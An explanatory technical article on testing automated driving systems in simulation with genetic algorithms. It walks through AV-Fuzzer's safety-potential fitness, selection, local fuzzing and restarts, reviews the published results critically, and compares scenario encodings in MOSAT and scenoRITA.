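# Evolutionary search for adversarial driving test scenarios and perturbed manoeuvres

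## How driving software is tested in simulation and what a genetic algorithm adds

Evolutionary search is a method for finding traffic situations in which automated driving software fails. A test program generates a few situations, runs each one in a driving simulator with the software controlling a simulated car, and scores how close that car came to a collision or some other violation. It then recombines and alters the most dangerous situations to make the next set, and repeats this until the computing budget runs out. The danger comes mostly from the surrounding traffic, because the test program sets when the other cars change lane, brake or accelerate.

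The *driving system* is the automated driving software under test, from sensing to steering and braking, and the *ego vehicle* is the simulated car it controls. The test generator sets the behaviour of every other simulated vehicle, called an *NPC vehicle* (from "non-player character", a video-game term). A *scenario* is one complete test, which specifies the road, the starting positions and what every NPC vehicle does over time.

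### The driving system and its loop with the simulator

Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, describe the usual layout of software for a driverless taxi. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to detect obstacles, traffic signs and lights. Prediction estimates where the moving obstacles will go. Planning picks a short trajectory towards the destination, and control converts that trajectory into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. If a van in the next lane starts to drift sideways, perception supplies its position and speed, prediction extends its path into the taxi's lane, planning produces a slower trajectory, and control applies the brakes.

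A driving system with these separate parts has a modular design. An end-to-end design trains one neural network to go from sensor data to driving commands. The clearest example is PilotNet, which maps front-camera images to steering commands; *FaultGene* (2026) tests it alongside a modular system. Newer systems are harder to classify. TransFuser and UniAD are usually called end-to-end, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places them close to a hybrid because their training includes extra targets for intermediate steps such as perception. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that the label now refers to training the whole system for the final driving behaviour, and is a poor guide to how much internal structure the system has.

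Carmakers are moving towards end-to-end systems, and testing has not caught up. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked five practitioners at a car company to rate twelve open questions about testing, and the two rated highest both concerned end-to-end systems. The team then judged 16 papers on test methods to be relevant, and half of these used search or constraint solving. A search can often treat the driving system as a black box, because it only needs to start the software, give it inputs and record what the ego vehicle does. The system's design matters more afterwards, when an engineer has to work out why the car crashed.

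Testing the whole system takes more resources than testing perception alone, but it shows whether a fault in one part affects how the car drives. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a camera that loses the car in front for a single frame because of glare. The tracking software downstream will very likely fill the gap, leaving the car's driving unaffected. Component tests also miss faults that can arise from the interaction of parts that each work well enough alone.

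A whole-system test needs a closed loop. At each time step, the simulator passes the current state of the world to the driving system, as sensor data or in some simpler form. The driving system returns its commands, and the simulator applies them, moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and starts again. Replaying recorded sensor data can't replace this loop, because once the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded car did not, the rest of the recording no longer matches the ego vehicle's situation. The method takes a lot of computing time because the effects of a change can usually be found only by running the simulation. For example, if an NPC vehicle brakes at second three, the ego vehicle may swerve at second four and meet a different car at second seven.

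### Too rare to wait for, too many to list

The obvious alternative is to drive on real roads and see what happens. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. Let *R* be the probability of getting through any one mile without a failure. After *n* failure-free miles, a developer can claim reliability *R* with confidence

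C = 1 − Rⁿ, so that n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates a nearly unchanged American rate of 1.10.

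Waymo's fleet has now covered about that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. This is good evidence of how the service has performed, but it arrived after release, and the formula assumes a constant failure rate, which a software update can change overnight. It is little help to an engineer who wants to know this week whether a new planner has a flaw.

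Ordinary driving rarely produces the safety-critical events that a tester needs. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe two difficulties. These events are so infrequent that most data carry almost no information about them. The driving environment also has so many dimensions (roads, weather, the behaviour of every other road user) that the usual statistical methods for rare events work only on short scenes with few vehicles.

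Could experts simply write down the dangerous situations? To some extent they do. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, note that EU rules in force since August 2022 call for a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and for functions such as lane keeping even spell them out. But a list of this kind can only sample what traffic may do. Take two NPC vehicles. Each second, each one picks one of three lane actions (move left, stay, move right) and one of ten speed levels:

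- options for one vehicle in one second: 3 × 10 = 30
- joint options for both vehicles: 30 × 30 = 900
- sequences over 20 seconds: 900²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵⁹

Many of these sequences are near-duplicates, and some are unrealistic, such as a car moving left twenty times in a row, but excluding them would still leave too many to simulate. Even if the vehicles chose a new action only every four seconds, there would be 900⁵ sequences, about 590 trillion, which would take about 19 million years to run at one simulation per second. The count also leaves out differences in weather, road layout, pedestrians and starting positions.

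### A score to guide the search, a rule to judge the run

A search through a space that large needs a way to tell which of two scenarios is more promising. It uses a *fitness function*, a formula that scores how dangerous a simulation run was. The *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether the run counts as a failure of the driving system.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a search-based testing problem as a tuple (T, D, F, O). T is the system under test, and D is the set of possible test inputs. The fitness function F assigns one or more numbers to each input, and the oracle O maps those numbers to pass or fail. In the paper's example of a lane-keeping function, the input is a road shape, the fitness value is the car's greatest distance from the centre line, and the test fails if that distance exceeds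 a threshold.

Here the oracle is only a cut-off on the fitness value, but the search still needs the fitness function to distinguish one passing scenario from another. Nearly every scenario passes, so a search with the oracle alone could not distinguish a run where the ego vehicle had 40 metres to spare from one where it had 40 centimetres. It would be sampling at random until it found a failure.

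A score also doesn't determine whether the software passed a test. Cars queueing at a traffic light normally stop a metre or two apart, which a function that measures distance scores as dangerous. An ego vehicle that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks a rule but gets a safe score because it is far from all other road users. Drivora, a testing platform for search-based methods built by Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026, *Drivora*), therefore separates the score from the verdict, though it computes both from the same recording of a run. In a search for collisions, the oracle checks whether a collision occurred, while the search receives the smallest distance to any NPC vehicle as feedback.

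If the fitness function is poor, the search wastes simulations on scenarios that bring it no closer to a failure. A poor oracle fills the results with false alarms, for instance by recording a failure of the driving system whenever another car hits it from behind.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A *genetic algorithm* is a search that keeps a population of candidates, favours the best-scoring ones and makes new candidates from them. It does this by *crossover*, which exchanges parts between two candidates, and *mutation*, which changes part of one candidate at random. In driving tests the candidate is usually a scenario, encoded as a *chromosome*. Each changeable element of the chromosome, such as what one vehicle does during one stretch of time, is a *gene*.

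Here is a toy case with invented scores. The ego vehicle drives in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. NPC vehicle X is some way ahead in the same lane, and NPC vehicle Y is in the left lane, slightly behind the ego vehicle. A run lasts ten seconds, and each NPC vehicle performs one manoeuvre in the first half and one in the second, so a chromosome has four genes. Scores run from 0 to 10, where 10 is a collision.

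| Scenario | X, first half | X, second half | Y, first half | Y, second half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hold speed | brake | hold speed | hold speed | 5 |
| B | hold speed | hold speed | hold speed | hold speed | 1 |
| C | hold speed | hold speed | accelerate | cut in | 4 |
| D | brake | accelerate | hold speed | hold speed | 2 |

All four runs pass the oracle. The algorithm chooses parents by tournament selection, which draws two scenarios at random and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose that in four draws A beats B, C beats D, A beats C, and D beats B. The parents are then A, C, A again and D, while B has no offspring because it lost both times it was drawn.

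The first pair, A and C, undergoes crossover by swapping vehicle Y between the two scenarios. The remaining A and D each get one random mutation. Each of the four children is then simulated and scored.

| Child | How it arose | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | X from A, Y from C | Y pulls into the gap just as X brakes | 8 |
| F | X from C, Y from A | everyone holds speed | 1 |
| G | A, with X accelerating at first | X brakes, but from further away | 3 |
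| H | D, with Y cutting in at the end | Y merges behind the ego vehicle | 2 |

The best four of the eight, E, A, C and G, survive. The average score has risen from 3 to 5, and the population now contains a near miss, E, that was in none of the original scenarios. The oracle reports nothing until a later generation shifts one of the manoeuvres and turns E into a crash.

Crossover also produced F, which repeats B, and it took a simulation to discover this. Such waste is normal. Sorokin and colleagues go further and replace some of the weaker candidates with random ones in every generation to keep the population from becoming too uniform.

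This example was chosen to suit a genetic algorithm. It works because combining half of A with half of C produces a worse scenario than either, and because small changes to a scenario change its score only modestly. Where neither condition holds, a genetic algorithm is little better than random search and takes more bookkeeping. Experiments are needed to show how far real driving scenarios meet these conditions. As Schütt and colleagues point out, optimisation methods cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenario in the space, so even a long search that ends without a crash does not show that the driving system is safe.

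### From parking assistants to complete driving stacks

Evolutionary testing of driving software predates robotaxis. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, Bühler and Wegener (2004) treated test design for an automated parking system as an optimisation problem. Their search converged faster with a fitness function based on an area than with one based on a distance. Driver-assistance functions came next. The survey by Zhong and colleagues lists evolutionary tests of a forward collision warning in 2016 and of automated emergency braking in 2018. In 2020, AV-Fuzzer applied the method to a complete driving stack, searching for safety violations in version 3.5 of Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) still builds on AV-Fuzzer's genetic algorithm.

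Apollo and Autoware are the open-source modular stacks that appear repeatedly in this research. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) cites the documentation of Apollo 9 and a software bridge that connects Autoware to CARLA, an open-source simulator. Drivora includes twelve driving systems, some modular, some end-to-end and some built on vision-language models.

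CARLA is the most widely used simulator for evaluating driving systems, according to Cheng and colleagues. Its developers released version 0.10.0 with a new graphics engine in December 2024 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*) and updated the version for the previous engine nine months later (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). Sorokin and colleagues used BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity for lane keeping, and industry uses commercial products such as Siemens PreScan. LGSVL, the simulator used by AV-Fuzzer and several of its successors, is no longer maintained, so anyone who wants to rerun those early searches as published has to port them first.

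## One search step by step: how AV-Fuzzer perturbs manoeuvres

AV-Fuzzer, which tested Apollo 3.5 in 2020, is small enough to follow from start to finish. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues added a closer search around near misses to an ordinary genetic algorithm, along with a fresh start for when the main search stalls. Fuzzing is an older way of testing software by feeding a program many altered inputs to see what breaks. AV-Fuzzer alters the manoeuvres of the NPC vehicles.

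Before a search starts, the user fixes the road, the number of NPC vehicles and their starting positions. Li and colleagues used two environments in the LGSVL simulator, a freeway and an urban road. In both, every vehicle starts from rest at some distance from the others, and the ego vehicle has to drive to the far end of the road. The search changes only what the NPC vehicles do after they set off. A run counts as a violation if the ego vehicle crashes because it failed to keep a safe distance from the car in front or to yield to a vehicle with the right of way.

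### What the search can change

In AV-Fuzzer, each gene is one manoeuvre by one NPC vehicle at one point in the run. The vehicle can follow its lane, change lane, or speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s (about 148 km/h). The simulator carries out the manoeuvre, so the vehicle takes time to reach its target. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, six genes describe a short scenario with two NPC vehicles. One drives at 50 mph, moves to the left lane and then moves back to the right. The other changes to the right lane, drives at 60 mph and then slows to 40. Each gene covers five seconds in the version that Lu, Tian and colleagues later ran on a newer release of Apollo for *DYNNPC* (2024).

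Mutation picks one of these manoeuvres at random and, with probability 0.3, replaces it with another allowed manoeuvre. For example, an NPC vehicle might overtake the ego vehicle and pull in close ahead of it. A mutation that makes the NPC vehicle speed up afterwards widens the gap and removes the danger, while one that makes it slow down leaves the ego vehicle less time and distance to react. Mutation does not favour either change, so the search distinguishes them by their simulation scores.

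Crossover picks one NPC vehicle from each of two scenarios and swaps them, with probability 0.4. A swap like this produced the near miss in the toy example above. It moves a car's whole sequence of manoeuvres, which makes sense because the danger often lies in the sequence. Overtaking and then braking is a threat, for example, while either manoeuvre alone may be harmless. But the effect of a sequence can depend on where the car starts. Hard braking in the second time slot endangers an ego vehicle following behind but not one already well ahead.

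If each scenario gets one chance at each operation, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of them go through a generation unchanged. Li and colleagues tried several rates within the range recommended in the genetic algorithm literature and kept the pair that led to violations soonest. The search times they report for Apollo therefore come from settings tuned on Apollo.

### Safety potential

The score rests on the *safety potential*, the distance the ego vehicle can travel without a collision minus the distance it needs to stop:

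δ = d_safe − d_stop

The stopping distance assumes the hardest braking that is still comfortable for passengers. Several of the same researchers had already used this measure to study hardware and software faults. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail on how to compute it. There, d_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path. The edges of its lane count as objects, so drifting out of the lane also lowers the score. d_stop is the distance the vehicle would travel in an emergency stop if it braked at a constant rate and held its steering angle. The researchers found no usable formula for this on a bend, so they calculated the stop in small time steps.

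On a straight road the formula is simple. A vehicle with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs

d_stop = v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 400 / 8 = 50 m. The safety potential is 60 − 50 = +10 m with 60 m of free road ahead, and 38 − 50 = −12 m with 38 m.

A negative value is a warning and doesn't mean that a crash has happened or will happen. If d_safe is the gap to the car in front, and that car is also travelling at 20 m/s, then a gap of 38 m is nearly two seconds of headway, which is ordinary driving. The −12 means only that the ego vehicle could not stop comfortably in time if the car ahead stopped instantly. The value also depends heavily on the braking rate. Li and colleagues measured that Apollo needs at least 8.75 m to stop from 41 km/h, a braking rate of about 7.4 m/s². At that rate the ego vehicle would stop in 27 m, and the same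 38 m gap would score +11.

A single manoeuvre can greatly change the ego vehicle's safety potential. Jha and colleagues describe a highway case in which all vehicles were travelling at 33.5 m/s and another car's lane change cut the safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. They then corrupted the throttle command, which reduced the safety potential to below zero. AV-Fuzzer tries to reach the same result by changing only how the surrounding traffic moves.

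The fitness of a scenario is its lowest safety potential at any moment of the run:

F = min over t of δ(t)

Only the worst moment of a run counts, so a run with a single dip to −12 ranks as more dangerous than one that stays at −11 for ten seconds. Li and colleagues took measurements four times a second. Each measurement pauses the simulation, so they had to trade accuracy against speed. At 20 m/s the ego vehicle travels 5 m between measurements, and the true minimum may fall in between. They treat a vehicle as safe only if δ is positive both along the road and sideways, but don't explain how the two values combine into the single number the formula uses.

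### Selection, and a sign that has to be reversed

AV-Fuzzer uses *roulette selection* to choose which scenarios go forward. Each scenario gets a slice of an imaginary wheel in proportion to its score. The program adds up the scores to get a total *T*, draws a random number between 0 and *T*, and keeps the scenario whose slice contains that number. This deliberately gives a weak scenario a small chance of surviving, because one of its cars may prove dangerous after a swap.

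Li and colleagues' equations minimise F, because a low safety potential means danger, but their account of selection favours scenarios with higher fitness scores, and their diagram of the algorithm shows scores of 95 and 120. Both can be right only if the program reverses the sign of F before selection. The following example uses four invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Lowest safety potential F | Slice if F is the score | Reversed score, 40 − F | Chance of selection |
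|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +30 | 30 | 10 | 7% |
| Q | +10 | 10 | 30 | 22% |
| R | −2 | impossible | 42 | 31% |
| S | −12 | impossible | 52 | 39% |

If F itself is the score, the total is 30 + 10 − 2 − 12 = 26. The slice for P, the safest scenario, is wider than the whole wheel, so P wins every draw, and the two dangerous scenarios have slices of negative width. Subtracting F from a constant fixes both problems, because it makes every score positive and gives S the largest slice.

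How strongly the search favours dangerous scenarios depends on this constant, which Li and colleagues do not give. With 100 in place of 40, the chance of picking S drops to 30% and that of P rises to 19%, so selection is only slightly better than a random draw. With 30, P has no chance of being picked.

A later tool, *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024), avoids this issue by carrying over the best-scoring 25% of scenarios instead of using roulette-wheel selection. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The tool keeps AV-Fuzzer's vehicle swap, local fuzzer and restart. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also state the reversal explicitly for one of their measures, where a smaller distance between the two vehicles gives a higher fitness.

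This conversion is worth checking first in the code when rerunning AV-Fuzzer, because a search with the wrong sign still runs and prints scores but evolves increasingly safe traffic. Besides the code that Li and colleagues released, there are at least two public reimplementations, *AV-Fuzzer* for Apollo 6.0 by the GitHub user mfkiwl and Singapore Management University's *Reimplementation-AVFuzzer* (2023).

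### Looking closer, then starting again

A small change to a near-miss scenario may cause a crash, and the main search can easily miss that change. AV-Fuzzer therefore has a *local fuzzer*. When a scenario with a very low safety potential appears after the first few generations, the main search pauses. The program fills a new population with copies of that scenario, called the seed, mutates them at a rate of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.3, and scores the variants with the same fitness function. Crossover is of little use at this stage, because swapping a car between two identical scenarios changes nothing.

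Suppose the ego vehicle in the earlier overtaking example just managed to brake in time. In one variant, the overtaking car slows to 20 mph after pulling in, instead of the seed's 30. In another, it changes lane one time slot later. The program reports any variant that ends in a crash. After five generations, the main search resumes, and the most dangerous variant replaces the seed if it beat the seed's score.

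Li and colleagues don't say how low the safety potential has to be before the local fuzzer takes over. That threshold determines how the search budget is split between exploring new scenarios and searching near promising ones. The local fuzzer hardly ever runs if the threshold is too strict, and spends hours on unproductive scenarios if it is too loose.

The opposite problem is a population that has stopped improving, probably because it has reached a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. If the current fitness is no better than the average of the last five generations, AV-Fuzzer performs a *random restart*. It draws 1,000 scenarios with random manoeuvres, works out the path each NPC vehicle would follow, and compares these paths with those in every past scenario. The candidates least similar to past scenarios become the new population.

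The comparison uses each vehicle's position once per second. Suppose two cars start from the same spot, one at 15 m/s and the other at 18 m/s. After one, two and three seconds they are 3, 6 and 9 metres apart, so the Euclidean distance between the two paths is √(9 + 36 + 81), or about 11 m. This distance can be calculated without the simulator, which would take 60 hours to run all 1,000 candidates at 3.6 minutes each.

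Li and colleagues expect the search space to contain many local optima, which can trap the search but may each be a different way of making Apollo crash. They chose a genetic algorithm partly because it tends to keep varied solutions. Searching closely around one optimum and then restarting far away makes sense for the same reason. But the restart distance is based only on the traffic, not on how the ego vehicle responds to it. Two scenarios with quite different traffic can expose the same fault, and AV-Fuzzer does tend to find one type of crash repeatedly.

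### Thirteen violations in twenty hours

Li and colleagues compared AV-Fuzzer with two other methods on Apollo 3.5. Random fuzzing draws the NPC manoeuvres without feedback. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which manoeuvres bring the ego vehicle closer to failure. Each method had ten hours in each environment, enough for about 167 simulations at an average of 3.6 minutes each.

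| | AV-Fuzzer | Adaptive stress testing | Random fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, freeway | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Violations, urban road | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| First violation, freeway | 177 min | 296 min | none |
| First violation, urban road | 162 min | 224 min | not given |
| Average time per violation, freeway | 120 min | 200 min | over 600 min |
| Average time per violation, urban road | 75 min | 300 min | 600 min |

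Each average is the ten hours divided by the number of violations. For adaptive stress testing, Li and colleagues report 300 minutes for the freeway and 200 for the urban road. These figures appear to be swapped, since three violations on the freeway give an average of 200 minutes and two on the urban road give 300.

AV-Fuzzer needed 45 to 50 simulations to reach its first violation in either environment. That is quick for a complete driving stack, but it also shows that the genetic algorithm had few scenarios to work with. Li and colleagues give no population size, but the simulation budget limits it. On the urban road, the local fuzzer ran for five generations on each of eight seeds, or 40 generations in total. With 167 simulations, that allows at most about four new ones per generation on average, even if the main search used none. The experiments by Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also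 work out at four scenarios per generation. With so few candidates, a genetic algorithm is close to just making small changes to one good scenario. More hardware would help, since Cheng and colleagues found that throughput on their own platform grows almost in proportion to the number of simulations running in parallel.

To test how much the local fuzzer contributes, Li and colleagues removed it and report that the mean time to a violation changed by a factor of about 1.8. They write that the time is "reduced" without it, but they offer the figure as evidence that the local fuzzer helps, so they must mean that the search became slower. At that rate, a violation would take about 216 minutes on the freeway and 135 on the urban road, and twenty hours would produce around seven violations instead of 13. Adaptive stress testing found five, so most of AV-Fuzzer's lead over that method seems to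 come from the local fuzzer's search around near misses. This search is also the part of the design most likely to produce several versions of the same crash.

The number of seeds equals the number of violations in both environments, five on the freeway and eight on the urban road. Each near miss may have led to one crash that Li and colleagues counted, though they don't say so.

They think reinforcement learning did worse because it has to meet similar situations many times before it learns. Vehicle paths in a detailed simulator consist of continuous values and almost never repeat, so the method needs a long history, and 167 runs are very few for that. More time didn't fully solve the problem, however, since adaptive stress testing found just two types of violation in 200 hours.

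A larger doubt is that AV-Fuzzer's lead may be due to luck. Li and colleagues report only one search per method in each environment, although every part of the algorithm involves random draws. If AV-Fuzzer and adaptive stress testing found violations at the same rate, and the violations were independent, a split of 13 to 5 or better in AV-Fuzzer's favour would occur about once in 20 tries. The violations aren't independent, however, because of how the local fuzzer works.

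Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues rebuilt AV-Fuzzer for the CARLA simulator and ran it ten times. It found between 144 and 378 collisions per run, with an average of 243. The highest count was 2.6 times the lowest, which matches the 13 to 5 ratio between AV-Fuzzer and adaptive stress testing. This is a good reason not to take 2.6 as the size of AV-Fuzzer's advantage over that method. The spread may not carry over to Apollo, because CARLA's built-in traffic manager drove the ego vehicle and was much easier to crash, colliding in a quarter of the random scenarios. The evidence for an advantage over random fuzzing is stronger. In CARLA, AV-Fuzzer's worst run found more collisions than the average random run, which found 99.

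### Two hundred hours, and a newer Apollo

Li and colleagues then ran AV-Fuzzer for another 90 hours in each environment. It found 46 more violations, bringing the total to 59. They had sorted the first 13 into five types, including a late reaction to a car cutting in, and all 46 new ones were variants of those types. They conclude that the search had reached saturation.

The rate of violations had also dropped, from one every 92 minutes in the first 20 hours to one every 235 minutes in the next 180. The restarts may be responsible, since each one steers the search away from places where it has already found something. The high rate in the first 20 hours may also have been due to chance.

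The finding of "no new type" depends on how Li and colleagues grouped the failures. They did this themselves, by looking at the vehicles' paths and the probable weakness in Apollo, and report no fixed rule or second opinion. They compare one example of each type and find that the paths lie 25 to 86 metres apart, but without the distances *within* a type, this can't confirm that the groups are real. Broad groups also make it easier to reach the point where no new types appear. Lu and colleagues later used a stricter definition, under which two failures share a pattern only if they match in what went wrong, how many NPC vehicles took part and with what manoeuvres, and which part of the software was at fault.

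They applied it to AV-Fuzzer's open-source version on Apollo 8.0, in five 12-hour searches on a four-lane straight road. With runs capped at 30 seconds, AV-Fuzzer ran an average of 666 scenarios per search and reported 246 violations. This is far more than the 13 on Apollo 3.5, but Lu and colleagues also counted crossing illegal lines, running red lights and failing to reach the destination. They judged that the ego vehicle had caused only 37 of the 246, or 15%, and the first of those took 81 minutes to appear. Li and colleagues had judged the ego vehicle to be at fault in all the accidents they reported. Much of this gap probably comes from Li and colleagues' narrower definition of a violation. The encoding also contributes, because a mutation can set a new target speed in every five-second slot, and AV-Fuzzer's NPC vehicles changed speed far more abruptly than those of the four other methods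 in the comparison.

In the same experiment, AV-Fuzzer found an average of 4.8 patterns per search but only five different patterns across all five searches, so it does seem to saturate quickly on a given road. Other methods found more patterns in Apollo on the same road with the same time budget. BehAVExplor, which looks for new kinds of behaviour by the ego vehicle, averaged 10.2 per search, and Lu and colleagues' own method averaged 11.8.

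## Encoding traffic situations and altering how other vehicles drive

A genetic algorithm can only find hazards that its chromosomes can encode. AV-Fuzzer's chromosomes encode what a few cars do on a road the user has chosen, which is probably one reason it keeps finding the same kinds of crash. In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) ran AV-Fuzzer on a map of San Francisco with 91 junctions and 201 traffic signals. All its traffic stayed on one straight stretch of road, so the search could not have tested Apollo at a junction or signal, however long it ran.

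Adding genes to an encoding lets the search reach more scenarios, but many of the added ones are harmless. The designer has to decide how much of an NPC vehicle's behaviour the search can vary.

### Four ways to describe traffic

The table compares four encodings for a single NPC vehicle over 20 seconds. The gene counts are illustrative.

| Encoding | What a gene sets | Genes | What the search cannot reach |
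|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | a distance, speed or start time in a fixed story | 4 | any other story |
| Manoeuvre sequence | one manoeuvre in each five-second slot | 4 | manoeuvres missing from the list |
| Continuous trajectory | acceleration and steering every half second | 80 | very little, given enough simulations |
| Driving strategy | a start position, a speed and an aim such as overtaking | 3 | driving that the vehicle's planner never produces |

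*Realistic Safety-critical Scenarios Search for Autonomous Driving System via Behavior Tree* (Zhang, Ming and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of scenario parameters. An NPC vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle approaches roadworks, cuts in and drives on. Four numbers describe the whole event: the NPC vehicle's head start, its distance from the roadworks when it changes lane, the duration of the lane change, and its final speed. A search over these numbers can find the worst version of this cut-in, but it cannot make the vehicle brake afterwards or add a second car that blocks the ego vehicle's escape.

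Even a scenario encoded with only four numbers can be invalid. If the lane change starts too close to the roadworks, for example, the NPC vehicle hits them. Zhang and colleagues note that existing methods often overlook such cases. They prefer to take the sequence of events from a recorded drive and the parameter ranges from statistics on real cut-ins. They also constrain variables relative to each other, for instance by requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the one it passes, and estimate that one such constraint shrinks the search space about tenfold.

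Continuous trajectories can describe almost any movement, but encoding them takes more genes, which greatly enlarges the search space. With only ten levels per gene, four genes allow 10,000 scenarios and 80 genes allow 10⁸⁰.

When the chromosome encodes driving strategies, a small planner computes the NPC vehicle's exact movements during the run, as in the DynNPC tool by Lu and colleagues. Because the planner responds to the ego vehicle, the same chromosome can produce different traffic with a newer version of Apollo. This makes it harder to use an old failure as a repeatable test.

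Some encodings fall between these types. PAFOT uses a manoeuvre sequence, but Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues define each manoeuvre relative to the ego vehicle. They draw a grid of nine rectangles with the ego vehicle in the middle, and each gene gives an NPC vehicle a target rectangle and a speed. The search therefore doesn't have to learn how to bring traffic close to the ego vehicle. The grid may bring traffic too close, though, because each rectangle is as long as the ego vehicle. A car of the same length centred in the rectangle ahead would touch the ego vehicle's bumper.

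*SafePlanner* (2026) combines transitions between driving scenes in Apollo's planner with NPC behaviours. Its 20,635 tests exercised 84% of the functions in the planning code but only 63% of the decision outcomes, even though the encoding was built around that code.

### Motifs in MOSAT

*MOSAT* (Tian et al., 2022) builds its scenarios from both single manoeuvres and *motif patterns*, which are series of manoeuvres likely to challenge the driving system. One such series could be overtaking, pulling in and then braking.

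If the list holds six single manoeuvres, three random draws produce this particular series with probability 1/6³ = 1/216. If the list also holds four motifs and the series is one of them, a single draw produces it with probability 1/10. A mutation that replaces or moves a whole motif also keeps its manoeuvres in order, whereas changing one manoeuvre at a time can easily disrupt that order.

The drawback is that the motifs reflect somebody's prior idea of what is dangerous. The search can still build other sequences from single manoeuvres, but it will try them less often.

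MOSAT's genetic algorithm searches for scenarios that are varied as well as dangerous. It also alternates scenarios from several parallel searches within one long drive, so Apollo encounters different disturbances in succession. Tian and colleagues report 11 types of safety violation in Apollo, six more than earlier techniques found on the same road. A later comparison, *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems* (2025), reran MOSAT for 24 hours at a time on a road in San Francisco. MOSAT generated an average of 3,541 scenarios per run, of which 57 (one in 62) caused a violation. These violations fell into six types, and no new type appeared after hour 19. The drop from 11 types to six may only reflect a different road or way of sorting violations.

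Comparisons between whole tools cannot show how much the motifs contribute, because the tools also differ in their scores and selection rules. The scenoRITA paper tests an encoding more directly.

### Obstacles that evolve in scenoRITA

AV-Fuzzer treats a whole scenario, including its vehicles, as one candidate, whereas scenoRITA treats each obstacle as a candidate with its own fitness scores and groups 10 to 30 obstacles into a scenario. An obstacle has nine genes: identification number, start, destination, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. A path-finding algorithm similar to the one Apollo uses for its own routes picks the lanes between start and destination, and simple steering and speed controllers move the obstacle along them.

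Mutation can redraw any of these properties, or add or remove an obstacle. Crossover swaps a run of neighbouring genes between two obstacles in the same scenario to create new ones. The results can be absurd, such as a pedestrian who inherits a car's speed of 50 km/h.

Huai and colleagues therefore set limits for each type of road user. Vehicles may travel at 8 to 110 km/h and be 4 to 14.5 metres long, bicycles may travel at 6 to 30 km/h, and pedestrians may travel at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h. When a gene's value is outside its range, the program replaces it with a random value inside the range. The start and destination must also be on the map and have a valid path between them.

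*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, tested the effect of this design by comparing the full version with random generation and with a restricted genetic algorithm that moves whole obstacles between scenarios, as AV-Fuzzer does. On three maps, the full version found 1,026 distinct violations in Apollo, the restricted version 831 and random generation 826. Nearly all of the 24% improvement over random generation therefore came from letting the search rebuild the obstacles themselves.

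The 2023 comparison with other tools, on Apollo 7.0, shows much larger differences, but the tools were not compared on equal terms. The table shows totals over five runs for each tool. AutoFuzz is another fuzzer for driving systems. The scenario counts for scenoRITA come from its hourly rate.

| Map | Tool | Hours | Scenarios | Distinct violations | Scenarios per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
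| San Francisco | scenoRITA | 60 | about 24,450 | 431 | 57 |
| San Francisco | AV-Fuzzer | 60 | 2,651 | 7 | 379 |
| Borregas Avenue | scenoRITA | 60 | about 27,450 | 305 | 90 |
| Borregas Avenue | AutoFuzz | 5 | 500 | 37 | 14 |

scenoRITA's lead over AV-Fuzzer is about 62 times when measured per hour, but seven times per scenario. Most of the hourly lead comes from a lightweight simulation built into Apollo, which moves the ego vehicle wherever the planner puts it and can run many scenarios in parallel. AutoFuzz found more distinct violations per hour than scenoRITA, although each AutoFuzz run could last no longer than an hour. That comparison overstates AutoFuzz's advantage, because repeats become more common as a search goes on and 35 of its 37 violations were slow lane changes. Still, these figures don't support the claim that scenoRITA is seven times as effective.

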